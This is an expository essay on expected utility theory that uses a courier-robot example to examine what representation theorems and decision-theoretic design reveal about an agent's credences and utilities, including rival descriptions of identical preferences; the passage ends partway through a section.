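# Does designing an agent to maximise expected utility settle how it represents probabilities and preferences?

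## What does it mean for an agent to have probabilities and utilities?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice when an agent doesn't know what its act will bring about. Its central rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of how much the agent wants each possible outcome, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Economists use the rule to predict behaviour, philosophers to judge whether behaviour is rational, and computer scientists to build artificial agents.

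Decision-theoretic design is the practice of building or describing an agent by the rule that it maximises expected utility. Anyone who applies this rule to an agent assigns it probabilities and utilities, but it is less clear what must be true of the agent for the assignment to be correct. One machine may contain both sets of numbers and multiply them together, while another makes all the same choices without containing any such numbers. Philosophers disagree about how much a decision-theoretic design settles about the agent's internal workings.

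### A courier with two paths

Suppose a courier robot has to carry a parcel across a park. It can take a short muddy path or a long paved one, and its probability for rain is 0.3. The short path is worth 10 if the weather stays dry and 0 if it rains. The long path is worth 6 either way.

| | Dry (0.7) | Wet (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short muddy path | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Long paved path | 6 | 6 | 6 |

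The two paths are the robot's acts. Dry and wet weather are the states, the conditions outside its control that decide how each act turns out. The numbers attached to the states are credences, or degrees of confidence. They run from 0, for certainty that a state does not hold, to 1, for certainty that it does, and across all the states they add up to 1. The numbers attached to the outcomes are utilities, which measure how strongly the agent wants each outcome. In the notation of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an act A that leads to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ has the expected utility

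EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

where Cr stands for credence and U for utility. For the short path this gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and for the long path 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6. The robot takes the short path.

The word "expected" is technical. The short path has an expected utility of 7, but any single delivery by it is worth either 10 or 0. The short path wins because rain is unlikely enough, not simply because dry weather is likelier than rain. At a credence in rain of 0.45, dry weather would still be likelier, but the short path's expected utility would drop to 5.5 and the rule would select the long path. The two paths tie at a credence in rain of 0.4.

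The sum also assumes that the weather does not depend on the choice of path. When states do depend on acts, theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the formula, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the rival answers of causal and evidential decision theory. Both give the same result for the courier.

Schwarz uses "utility" for everything that motivates an agent, from bodily cravings to moral commitments, weighed together, so it is not the same as pleasure, profit or welfare. Its scale is partly conventional. If the robot's designer doubles every utility in the table and adds 5, the expected utilities become 19 and 17, and the short path is still best. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, changing the zero point or unit never alters which act is best, so there is no sense in which the robot wants an outcome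 worth 10 exactly twice as much as one worth 5. Changing the relative spacing between utilities, however, can alter which act is best. If the long path's utility rises from 6 to 8, the outcomes keep their order, but the long path now beats the short one by 8 to 7.

### Choosing an act and arriving at the choice

The rule to maximise expected utility specifies which acts to choose, given the agent's beliefs and desires, but leaves open how the agent gets to them. Schwarz says people commonly misunderstand it as a procedure in which the agent lists the acts, looks up the numbers, multiplies, adds and compares. Someone walking to a shop for soap could at any moment turn round, start running, check their shoelaces or hum the national anthem, and nobody could work out the expected utility of every such option.

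Calculating expected utility can even conflict with maximising it. Suppose that calculating delays the courier enough to lower utility by half a unit. Setting off at once by the short path has an expected utility of 7, while stopping to calculate and then taking the short path has 6.5. The calculation gives the courier no new information about the weather, so it cannot make up for the lost half unit.

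This leaves open how an agent could pick the best act every time without calculating, since it could hardly do so by luck. Part of Schwarz's answer is that the theory's idealised agent is already certain of everything its evidence entails, and so has nothing to work out. Real agents have habits, standing intentions and rules of thumb, which take little effort and often lead to the act that a full calculation would have picked. In a park where the chance of rain is 0.3 every day, a courier could take the short path out of habit. Schwarz regards such habits as techniques for maximising expected utility rather than as alternatives to it. Part of the case for this rests on counting an agent's inclination to follow a habit as something the agent values, which makes it easier for habitual behaviour to count as maximising expected utility. The courier's habit would also keep maximising expected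 utility only while the probability of rain stayed below 0.4 and the payoffs stayed the same.

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, makes a similar distinction between two uses of the theory. Agents can use it to guide action, as a method for deciding what to do, or it can be used normatively, as a standard for judging what they did. An act can meet the standard even if the agent never used the method. If most agents are poor at estimating expected utilities and do better with simple heuristics, the theory could even be a good standard but a bad method.

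### What "designed to maximise expected utility" can mean

A designer who says that an agent maximises expected utility may mean only that its choices fit that rule. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish an agent's function from its program. The agent function, or policy, maps everything the agent might have observed to what it then does. The agent program runs on a machine and produces those actions, and different programs can produce the same function. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If it earns a point for each clean square at each time step, then given some assumptions about its sensors and surroundings, no other agent has a higher expected score, even though nothing in its program represents a utility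 function.

Another designer may mean that the machinery carries out the calculation. This courier stores a number for rain and a number for each outcome, then multiplies, adds and compares. Russell and Norvig find this design attractive because one general algorithm works for any utility function, while fixed rules need rewriting when the goal changes. If the owner decides that a wet trip on the short path is worth 3 rather than 0, only one of this courier's stored numbers has to change.

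But a machine that calculates may still fail to choose as the rule requires. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call a program calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began deliberating. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They define perfect rationality as acting to maximise expected utility at every instant. Because choosing takes time, they conclude that no agent achieves this outside trivial environments.

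The phrase can also mean that the agent scores close to the best possible on a measure that the designer applies from outside. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and the courier's owner scores each trip by the table. A courier that always takes the short path averages 7, and one that takes the long path at random on one trip in twenty averages 6.95. The second courier's regret, its shortfall from the best possible average, is only 0.05 per trip, although one in twenty of its choices breaks the rule.

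The courier can also follow the rule and do worse on average. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but the courier has a credence of 0.3 in rain because of poor data. Taking the short path then fits the rule, given the courier's own credences, but brings an average of 5, when the long path would have brought 6.

Russell and Subramanian's proposal, bounded optimality, concerns an agent's performance. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best in its environment out of all those its hardware could run. They judge an agent first by its behaviour and leave open whether any thinking produces it. The best program might calculate expected utilities, or it might be a short list of reflexes.

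### What "represents a probability" can mean

Sometimes the phrase means that a theorist can describe the agent with a probability. An observer who knows the courier's payoffs and sees it take the short path can model it as having a credence of 0.3 in rain. A credence of 0.2 or 0.35 would fit equally well, since the courier would take the same path at any credence below 0.4. Observing more choices would narrow the range, and representation theorems specify what an observer would need. These theorems prove that preferences of a certain kind can be described as maximising expected utility. The result is a numerical representation, in which a theorist assigns numbers that need not correspond to numbers inside the agent. Schwarz says explicitly that utility functions can work like this. If psychologists found 23 separate factors behind human motivation, inhibiting and reinforcing one another,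 a single utility function could still model the whole network.

Many economists use probabilities and utilities only to describe an agent's pattern of choices. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) defends this behavioural reading, on which preferring one option to another is roughly choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. The reading leaves open what causes the choices, so the same model can cover deliberation, habit and impulse, and even the behaviour of rats and pigeons. Most philosophers who write on the subject favour a mentalistic reading, on which a preference is a state of mind, such as a judgement that one option is better all things considered.

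A related dispute is about what probabilities and utilities are. Constructivists hold that preferences are basic and that probabilities and utilities only summarise them. Realists about credences hold that credences, or degrees of belief, are psychological states that are distinct from preferences and help to cause them. Thoma points out that the rule to maximise expected utility means different things on these two views. For a constructivist, an agent with incoherent preferences has no utility function to maximise, so the rule becomes advice to have coherent preferences. A realist can say that such an agent has credences and utilities but fails to act on them properly.

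Engineers and neuroscientists often mean something stronger, that the agent has an internal representation. This is a state inside the agent that stands for something and that the agent's processing uses. Computing a probability from a state isn't enough to show that the state stands for that probability. Suppose the courier holds a humidity reading, and an engineer knows how often rain follows each level of humidity. The engineer can use the reading to compute a probability of rain, but the reading still stands for humidity.

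*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) raises this difficulty for research on the brain. In some vision experiments, researchers vary the contrast of an image to make its orientation harder to judge. An experimenter could decode probability distributions from neural activity that carries only an estimate of the contrast. Even if other parts of the brain used that estimate to compute uncertainty, it would not follow that the estimate represents uncertainty.

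Finally, a claim about representation may concern format, meaning how an agent encodes the information. The courier could hold its credence in rain as the stored number 0.3, as odds of 3 to 7, or as ten simulated afternoons of which three are wet. The choice of format can greatly change how much the agent must store. Schwarz imagines a robot with credences about 50 logically independent propositions. A full table would need an entry for every combination of true and false, which comes to 2⁵⁰, or more than a quadrillion. If the propositions are also probabilistically independent, 50 numbers are enough. Similarly, the robot might represent its uncertainty about the distance to a charging station as a bell curve, which needs only a mean and a variance, instead of storing a number for every distance. Where these simplifying assumptions hold, the compact format represents the same credences as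 the full table.

### From the distinctions to the question

Which of these things amounts to having a credence depends on what beliefs are. Schwarz supposes, as many philosophers do, that a person is just a large swarm of particles. On this view, something about the swarm must make it true that the person believes in extraterrestrial life. Being able to produce the sounds "there is life on other planets" is neither necessary nor sufficient for having that belief. An account of degrees of belief must also explain what makes a credence 0.3 rather than 0.35.

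According to functional accounts, a state is a belief or a desire because of its links to evidence, to other states and to action. On such an account, a state of the courier is a credence in rain if weather data change it and it affects the choice of path in the right way, whatever the state is made of.

According to representational accounts, to believe or desire something is to stand in the right relation to an internal representation with that content. On such an account, the courier has a credence in rain only if something inside it represents rain and plays the role characteristic of belief in its processing.

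Some philosophers combine the two views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists several, among them Jerry Fodor, for whom a belief is a sentence in an inner language of thought that plays a belief-like role. Others who accept inner representations compare them to maps or to patterns in a network, so philosophers who agree that beliefs are representations still disagree about their format. Schwarz's textbook starts from the functional view and treats credence and utility as Newton treated mass and force, as quantities that get their meaning from the laws they appear in.

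What a decision-theoretic design requires inside an agent therefore depends on the design and the kind of representation in question. If a courier's choices merely fit the rule, a theorist can describe it with probabilities and utilities, but it may or may not have credences or any state that stands for rain. If its machinery carries out the calculation, something in it must play the role of the 0.3, though perhaps in an unfamiliar format. Near-best performance is the hardest case to interpret, because a bare habit could produce a high score in one park on ordinary days but might not do so across many parks, climates and payoffs.

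## What do coherent preferences reveal about an agent's probabilities and utilities?

The courier's choice of the short path showed only that its credence in rain was below 0.4, and only to an observer who already knew its utilities. A representation theorem uses much more evidence than one choice. It uses the agent's preferences among a great many options, including options that nobody has offered it. Preferences are coherent if they satisfy the theorem's axioms. The theorem proves that, for any coherent preferences, at least one assignment of probabilities and utilities ranks the options by expected utility in the same order as the agent does.

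Inferring probabilities and utilities from preferences resembles measuring length. Rods can be ordered by length, and laying two end to end makes a longer one. Numbers can be ordered in the same way, and adding them matches laying rods end to end, so numbers can represent lengths. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott, 2024) explains that representation theorems prove such a match exists whenever the thing being measured has the right structure. A uniqueness result then establishes how much the numbers could differ and still represent the same thing. For length, only the choice of unit is free, such as inches or centimetres.

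Elliott also distinguishes necessary axioms from structural ones. Transitivity is necessary because no assignment of numbers could match the ranking of an agent that preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. Structural axioms ensure that there are enough options to make the numbers exact. One requires that for any two outcomes there is an option exactly halfway between them in value. An agent with only a few options could break this axiom and still maximise expected utility.

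### Ramsey's method

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a theorem of this kind in 1926. His problem was that beliefs and desires both affect every choice. A courier that takes the short path may be confident of dry weather, or it may hardly mind arriving late. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs his solution, which starts with a bet where the agent's beliefs favour neither side.

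Suppose the courier cares only about how long its trips take. The short path takes 10 minutes in dry weather and 40 in rain, and the long path always takes 20. An observer can find out which options the courier prefers but knows nothing yet about its credences, or about its utilities except that they are higher for shorter trips.

The observer begins by looking for an event that the courier treats as even odds. The toss of a coin in another town is a good candidate, provided that the courier doesn't care how the coin lands. Ramsey called propositions like this ethically neutral, meaning that their truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the agent wants anything else. The observer describes a bet that gives a 10-minute trip on heads and a 40-minute trip on tails, and then the same bet with the trips swapped. If the courier is indifferent between the two bets, its credence p in heads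 must satisfy

p · U(10 min) + (1 − p) · U(40 min) = p · U(40 min) + (1 − p) · U(10 min)

Since the two trips differ in utility, this equation holds only if p is 0.5.

The observer can now use the coin to build a scale of utilities. The zero point and unit are conventional, so the 40-minute trip can have utility 0 and the 10-minute trip 10. If the courier ranks a 23-minute trip level with a coin toss between those two, that trip has utility 5. If it ranks a 16-minute trip level with a coin toss between the 10-minute and 23-minute trips, the 16-minute trip has utility 7.5. By continuing to halve the intervals, the observer can place the long path's 20-minute trip below 6.25, then above 5.625, and eventually as close to 6 as they like. To extend the scale upwards, the observer looks for an outcome so good that the 10-minute trip is halfway between it and the 40-minute trip, and assigns that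 outcome utility 20.

With utilities in hand, the observer can read other credences off bets. Take a bet that yields outcome X if event E happens and outcome Y if it doesn't, and find a certain outcome Z that the agent ranks level with the bet. Then

Cr(E) = (U(Z) − U(Y)) / (U(X) − U(Y))

The short path is a bet of this kind, since it takes 10 minutes in dry weather and 40 minutes in rain. If the courier is indifferent between the short path and a guaranteed trip with a utility of 7, its credence in dry weather is (7 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 0.7, and its credence in rain is 0.3.

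If the courier's preferences are coherent, its other bets on rain must imply the same credence. Consider a bet that yields a 10-minute trip (worth 10) if it rains and a 20-minute trip (worth 6) otherwise. The courier should be indifferent between this bet and an outcome worth 7.2, because (7.2 − 6) / (10 − 6) is also 0.3. If it were instead indifferent between the bet and an outcome worth 8, the formula would give a credence in rain of 0.5. No single credence would then fit both this bet and the earlier one, so the courier's preferences would be incoherent.

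The formula shows why the method determines credences uniquely but leaves the zero point and unit of utility arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding 5 turns 7, 0 and 10 into 19, 5 and 25, but the credence is still (19 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.7. Elliott's version of Ramsey's theorem has this same uniqueness result. *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* also gives a version that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions.

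Ramsey assumed that the agent follows the expected utility rule. Bradley thinks this is acceptable in a method of measurement, since every measurement relies on some theory about the quantity being measured. But this assumption makes the theorem much weaker as an argument that rational agents must follow the rule. For example, one of Ramsey's axioms requires differences in value to be transitive. If the gap between A and B is at least as large as the gap between C and D, and the gap between C and D is at least as large as the gap between E and F, then the first gap must be at least as large as the last. Bradley finds no justification for this axiom except that it makes talk of such gaps meaningful.

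Offering a bet may also change a person's opinions, which is partly why Ramsey distrusted betting for money. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that Ramsey's own method has this fault, since it can require people to believe that a coin toss could make tomorrow sunny. Bradley replies that the observer can ask people what they would prefer if such bets were reliable. This saves the method only for subjects who can reflect on their preferences and report them, whereas Bradley notes that a method based purely on observing choices would work for earthworms too.

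### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries and Savage's acts

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory took probabilities as given. Its agents choose among lotteries with stated probabilities. If the courier ranks the 20-minute trip level with a lottery that has a 60 per cent chance of a 10-minute trip and a 40 per cent chance of a 40-minute trip, then the 20-minute trip has utility 6. The axioms require the ranking of lotteries to be complete and transitive, without jumps, and require that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with such preferences maximises expected utility, for a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. But the theorem can't be used to discover the courier's credence in rain, because rain has no stated probability.

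The statistician Leonard Savage removed this limitation in a book first published in 1954. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes the advance as a single set of axioms that yields both subjective probability and subjective utility. Savage's agents choose among acts, and an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. An agent's preferences among bets reveal its probabilities. Suppose the courier gets a quick trip if it wins a bet and a slow trip if it loses. If it would rather bet on dry weather than on a coin landing heads, it treats dry weather as more likely than heads.

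The main axioms, in plain words, are these.

| Axiom | What it requires | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive | Transitivity is a requirement of rationality; completeness is disputed |
| Sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome has no bearing on which act is better | Rationality |
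| State independence | The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever event they occur in | Rationality, or a rule for describing outcomes |
| Independence of prizes | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes | Rationality, as a link between belief and preference |
| Non-triviality | The agent prefers at least one act to another | Technical |
| Fine division | If the agent prefers one act to another, some finite division of the states is so fine that altering either act within any one part leaves the preference intact | Technical |

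The philosopher Patrick Suppes counted only the last two as technical. The decision theorist James Joyce added completeness and Savage's background assumption that every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. An agent doesn't seem irrational just because it has no opinion on how some exotic pair of acts compare.

Even the axioms with the best claim to be rational are disputed. The economist Maurice Allais described a choice between two options in a draw from 100 tickets. One option pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 10, and $1 million on the rest. Many people choose the certain million. When tickets 11 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the chance of $5 million. The sure-thing principle forbids the switch, because in both versions the two options pay the same as each other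 on those tickets. The independence of prizes faces a different objection. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that the reason for accepting it comes from expected utility theory, which Savage was trying to derive.

Dividing the possibilities finely turns comparisons into numbers. If the courier only treats rain as less likely than dry weather, its credence in rain could be anything below 0.5. A draw from a thousand tickets that the courier regards as equally likely can narrow this range. If it would rather bet on rain than on tickets 1 to 299, but would rather bet on tickets 1 to 301 than on rain, its credence in rain is between 0.299 and 0.301. The axiom guarantees ever finer divisions, so the range can keep narrowing without end. It also means that Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states.

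For acts with finitely many possible outcomes, Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function ranks events as the agent's bets do. Given those probabilities, there is a utility function for which the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. This utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Zynda (2000) stresses in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the uniqueness of the probabilities depends on assuming the expected utility rule. It also depends on giving each outcome the same utility in every state.

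*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* explains that Savage derives probabilities from preferences and then uses those probabilities to find utilities, while Ramsey derives utilities first and then probabilities. Savage therefore needs a rich supply of events, such as the thousand tickets, whereas Ramsey can manage with one even-odds event and a rich supply of outcomes.

Savage's theorem also requires a very rich set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Luce and Suppes. If one outcome is total bliss for everyone, some act must bring total bliss even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Savage compared such acts to construction lines in geometry, which help with a proof although they are not part of the figure. The comparison explains why the acts are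 useful, but the theorem still applies only if the agent has preferences about them. It is hard to see what a sensible preference about an impossible act would be.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: probabilities that shift with utilities

Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids impossible acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, sets out the result. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and every proposition has both a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. The desirability of "it rains" measures how welcome the news of rain would be. When A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average:

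U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The averaging axiom places "A or B" between A and B in the agent's ranking. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging alone is too weak, since some rankings satisfy it without coming from any probabilities and desirabilities of this form. The theory therefore adds an impartiality axiom, which is based on a test for equal probability. Suppose the agent ranks two incompatible propositions A and B level, and ranks a third, C, higher or lower. If it also ranks "A or C" level with "B or C", then A and B are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer for every such C. Bolker's theorem also assumes a complete, transitive and suitably continuous ranking, and a set of propositions in which every proposition divides into more specific ones.

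The test compares only propositions that the agent ranks level. For propositions at different places in the ranking, preferences leave some freedom in the probabilities. In Broome's statement of Bolker's uniqueness theorem, a new pair P′ and U′ represents the same preferences as P and U if and only if

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · U(A) + d)

U′(A) = (a · U(A) + b) / (c · U(A) + d)

where ad − bc is positive, c · U(A) + d is positive for every proposition A, and the new probabilities still give a certainty probability 1. If both descriptions give a certainty, such as "it rains or it doesn't", a desirability of 0, then b is 0 and d is 1. The formulas become

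P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · U(A))

U′(A) = a · U(A) / (1 + c · U(A))

Suppose the courier has credence 0.5 in rain and assigns desirability 1 to dry weather and −1 to rain. Dry weather with a quiet park has desirability 3, dry weather with a crowded park has desirability −1, and the courier considers the two equally likely. Setting a to 1 and c to 0.5 gives the new description on the right.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
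|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Dry and quiet | 0.25 | 3 | 0.625 | 1.2 |
| Dry and crowded | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Dry or rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking by desirability hasn't changed. A quiet dry day is still best, followed by dry weather, the certainty, and then rain and a crowded dry day, which are tied. The new numbers also average correctly, since 0.75 × 2/3 and 0.25 × −2 add up to 0. But rain was twice as likely as a quiet dry day in the original description, and it is less than half as likely in the new one. So the courier's preferences don't even determine which of these two events it considers more likely.

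The range of desirabilities determines how much freedom remains, because 1 + c · U(A) must be positive for every proposition. If the most and least desirable propositions have desirabilities of 3 and −1, c can be anything between −1/3 and 1, and the courier's probability for dry weather can be anything between 1/3 and 1. If desirabilities ran from −1,000 to 1,000, c would have to be between −0.001 and 0.001. If they have no limit in either direction, c must be 0. Probability is then unique, and utility is fixed except for its zero point and unit, as in Savage's theory.

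Broome warns against reading unlimited desirabilities as extreme desires. If a desirability scale is unlimited in only one direction, a limited scale can always represent the same preferences. No limited scale can do so if the original is unlimited in both directions, but Broome finds no intuitive account of what makes an agent's preferences require such a scale. It would be difficult to check whether a real agent had such preferences.

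Jeffrey accepted the looser result because his theory doesn't require agents to consider bets they believe impossible. Propositions keep their own probabilities when joined by "or", so agents don't have to imagine, for example, that a coin toss determines the weather. Joyce showed how to recover uniqueness by adding a second kind of evidence, the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. With suitable axioms for these judgements, the probabilities are unique and the utilities are fixed up to the choice of zero point and unit. But this result no longer relies on preferences alone, since the added judgements are strong enough to fix the probabilities by themselves.

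### When preferences have gaps

All these theorems assume that the agent can compare any two options in their domain. An agent that calculates a single expected utility for each option can always do this, but other agents may not be able to. Suppose the courier prefers the short path to any certain trip worth less than 6.5, and prefers any certain trip worth more than 7.5 to the short path. It has no preference between the short path and a certain trip worth 6.5 to 7.5. This differs from indifference, because a courier that was indifferent between the short path and a trip worth 7 would prefer a trip worth 7.1 to the short path. This courier has no preference between the short path and the trip worth 7.1 either.

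By Ramsey's formula, these preferences fit any credence in dry weather from 0.65 to 0.75, and so any credence in rain from 0.25 to 0.35. Elliott describes how theorists can weaken the completeness axiom and represent such an agent with imprecise credences and utilities. Imprecise utilities alone can produce the same range of credences. For example, the courier may rank the short path exactly level with a 17-minute trip, while its preferences fix the utility of that trip only to between 6.5 and 7.5.

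An agent's preferences can also be complete but cover too few options to determine its credences exactly. If the certain trips ranked just below and just above the short path are worth 6 and 7.5, an observer can infer only that the courier's credence in dry weather is between 0.6 and 0.75. Elliott complains that critics of representation theorems often treat any failure of uniqueness as if it left credences unconstrained, when weaker axioms can still confine them to a narrow range.

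If probabilities only summarise preferences, as constructivists think, then a gap in the courier's preferences makes its credence itself indeterminate within the range. On a realist view, the courier might still have an exact credence that its preferences don't reveal.

### Numbers without numerals in the head

Probabilists hold that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, but they need not think that an agent has numbers in its head. Elliott compares degrees of belief to body weight. A person can weigh 80 kilograms without having numbers attached to their body, and the figure describes how their weight relates to other weights. Elliott also quotes the philosophers Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, who say that there is nothing "0.69-ish" about a degree of confidence of 0.69, which would be 69 on a scale from 0 to 100.

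The numbers still carry information beyond the order of an agent's credences, because their ratios are meaningful under the expected utility rule. If a bet's prize is worth 10 and its consolation is worth 0, the bet is worth 6 at a credence of 0.6 and 3 at a credence of 0.3. The bet is twice as far above the consolation at the higher credence, whatever zero point and unit are used for utility. But the numbers don't need infinite precision. Ramsey left the mathematics unfinished, saying that completing it would be like working out a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two.

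Credences need not be made of preferences just because these theorems calculate them from preferences. People can calculate temperature from the height of mercury in a tube, but temperature is not the height of mercury. Elliott argues that the order in which a theorist constructs the numbers has no bearing on which quantity depends on the other. In 1926 Ramsey described a degree of belief as a causal property of the belief, roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced this psychological reading with one on which probability expresses a consistency condition for agents who maximise expected utility.

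## Can different credences produce exactly the same preferences?

Savage's uniqueness result assumes that the agent follows the expected utility rule and that utilities don't vary with the state. Without these assumptions, many different credences fit the same preferences. If a credence in rain of 0.3 and some other number both fit everything the courier prefers, realists about credences have to decide whether the two numbers describe different states of mind or the same one.

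### Leonard and Maurice

Zynda raised the problem with an example about two people, Leonard and Maurice. Leonard's credences are probabilities, and he prefers acts with higher expected utility. Maurice's degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Wherever Leonard has a credence of p, Maurice has a degree of belief of

b = 9p + 1

Maurice's numbers break the laws of probability. If Leonard's credences are 0.7 in dry weather and 0.3 in rain, Maurice's degrees of belief are 7.3 and 3.7. These add up to 11, but Maurice's number for a certainty is 10.

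If Maurice used the ordinary expected utility formula, he would sometimes disagree with Leonard. If the courier's long path were worth 6.8 instead of 6, Leonard would still prefer the short path, by 7 to 6.8. Maurice would prefer the long path, because he would get 7.3 × 10 + 3.7 × 0 = 73 for the short path and 7.3 × 6.8 + 3.7 × 6.8 = 74.8 for the long one. The value he gave the long path would also depend on how he divided up the possibilities. If he ignored the weather, which makes no difference on that path, he would get 10 × 6.8 = 68.

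Maurice therefore uses a different rule. For each event, he multiplies his degree of belief by the utility of the outcome, as Leonard does, but then subtracts that utility once:

Value(A) = (b(S₁) · U(O₁) − U(O₁)) + … + (b(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ) − U(Oₙ))

With the courier's original utilities, Maurice's total for the short path is (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63, and his total for the long path is (7.3 × 6 − 6) + (3.7 × 6 − 6) = 54. These are nine times Leonard's totals of 7 and 6. Because b − 1 is always 9p, each term in Maurice's sum is nine times the matching term in Leonard's, whatever the act. The two men therefore rank all acts in the same order.

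Zynda concludes that an agent doesn't necessarily have probabilities just because a theorist can represent it as having them. This threatens a popular argument for probabilism, on which rational preferences satisfy the axioms and anyone with such preferences has probabilistic credences. But Maurice's preferences satisfy the axioms too. Zynda thinks the argument can survive only if degrees of belief aren't real, if they are purely qualitative, or if something else, such as simplicity, shows that the probabilistic description is the only true one.

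### More descriptions of the same courier

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a conference talk with an accompanying draft paper, Elliott (2026) discusses Zynda's example and four others. The simplest multiplies every probability by 10 and leaves the formula unchanged. The courier then assigns 7 to dry weather and 3 to rain, and its paths are worth 70 and 60.

A multiplicative description replaces each probability p with 10 to the power of p. Dry weather gets about 5.01, rain about 2.00, a certainty 10 and an impossibility 1. When A and B can't both be true, the number for "A or B" is the product of their numbers instead of the sum, so "dry or rain" gets 5.01 × 2.00, or about 10, the number for a certainty. The value of an act is also a product, in which the number for each event is raised to the power of the outcome's utility. The short path gets 5.01¹⁰ × 2.00⁰, or about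 10⁷, and the long path gets 5.01⁶ × 2.00⁶, or about 10⁶. The exponents 7 and 6 are the ordinary expected utilities, so the order of the acts can't change.

Another description uses a rank-dependent theory, which adds a risk function to the agent's credences and utilities. The value of an act starts at the utility of its worst outcome. Each step up to a better outcome adds the gain in utility, multiplied by the risk function's value for the credence in doing at least that well. Suppose the courier's credences are the squares of the original probabilities, 0.49 for dry weather and 0.09 for rain, and its risk function takes square roots. The short path is worth 0 + √0.49 × 10 = 7, and the long path is still worth 6. This courier is less confident of dry weather than the original one, but it gives extra weight to the chance of a good outcome, which exactly cancels the change in credences. An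 appropriate risk function would also cancel any other change that keeps the credences in order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

The last description uses state-dependent utility, which means that an outcome's utility depends on the state in which it occurs. Suppose the courier's credence in rain is 0.6 instead of 0.3, and its credence in dry weather is 0.4 instead of 0.7. To keep its preferences the same, a theorist multiplies each utility by the old probability of the state and divides by the new one. Each utility in dry weather is therefore multiplied by 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, and each utility in rain by 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

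| | Dry (0.4) | Wet (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short muddy path | 17.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Long paved path | 10.5 | 3 | 6 |

This courier expects rain but cares more about how its trips go on dry days. The theorist could have chosen almost any credence in rain, as long as every state that had a positive probability before still has one. At 0.9, the factors would be 7 for dry weather and 1/3 for rain, and the paths would still be worth 7 and 6. Jeffrey's theory also allows descriptions that differ on which of two events is more likely, but in that theory the range of the agent's desirabilities limits how much they can differ.

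| Description | Dry | Rain | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 6 |
| Rescaled | 7 | 3 | 70 | 60 |
| Maurice's | 7.3 | 3.7 | 63 | 54 |
| Multiplicative | 5.01 | 2.00 | 10⁷ | 10⁶ |
| Rank-dependent | 0.49 | 0.09 | 7 | 6 |
| State-dependent | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7 | 6 |

Ordinary preferences can involve state-dependent utilities. For example, someone may value an umbrella more than sunglasses in rain and less in sunshine. Such preferences can violate Savage's axioms because the person's ranking of the two prizes changes with the state. The courier's ranking doesn't change, because multiplying all the dry-weather utilities by 1.75 leaves their order intact. A courier that really had a credence of 0.6 in rain and the utilities in the table would therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but his theorem would assign it a credence of 0.3. Meacham and Weisberg (2011),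 in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems can't correctly represent agents with state-dependent utilities, and suggest that people may be such agents.

### Reversing the goal and the planning together

A theorist can also change the utilities and leave the credences alone. A courier could assign every outcome the negative of its original utility and pick the act with the lowest expected utility. The short path would score −7 and the long path −6, so the courier would take the short path. It would also make the same choice as the original courier in every other case.

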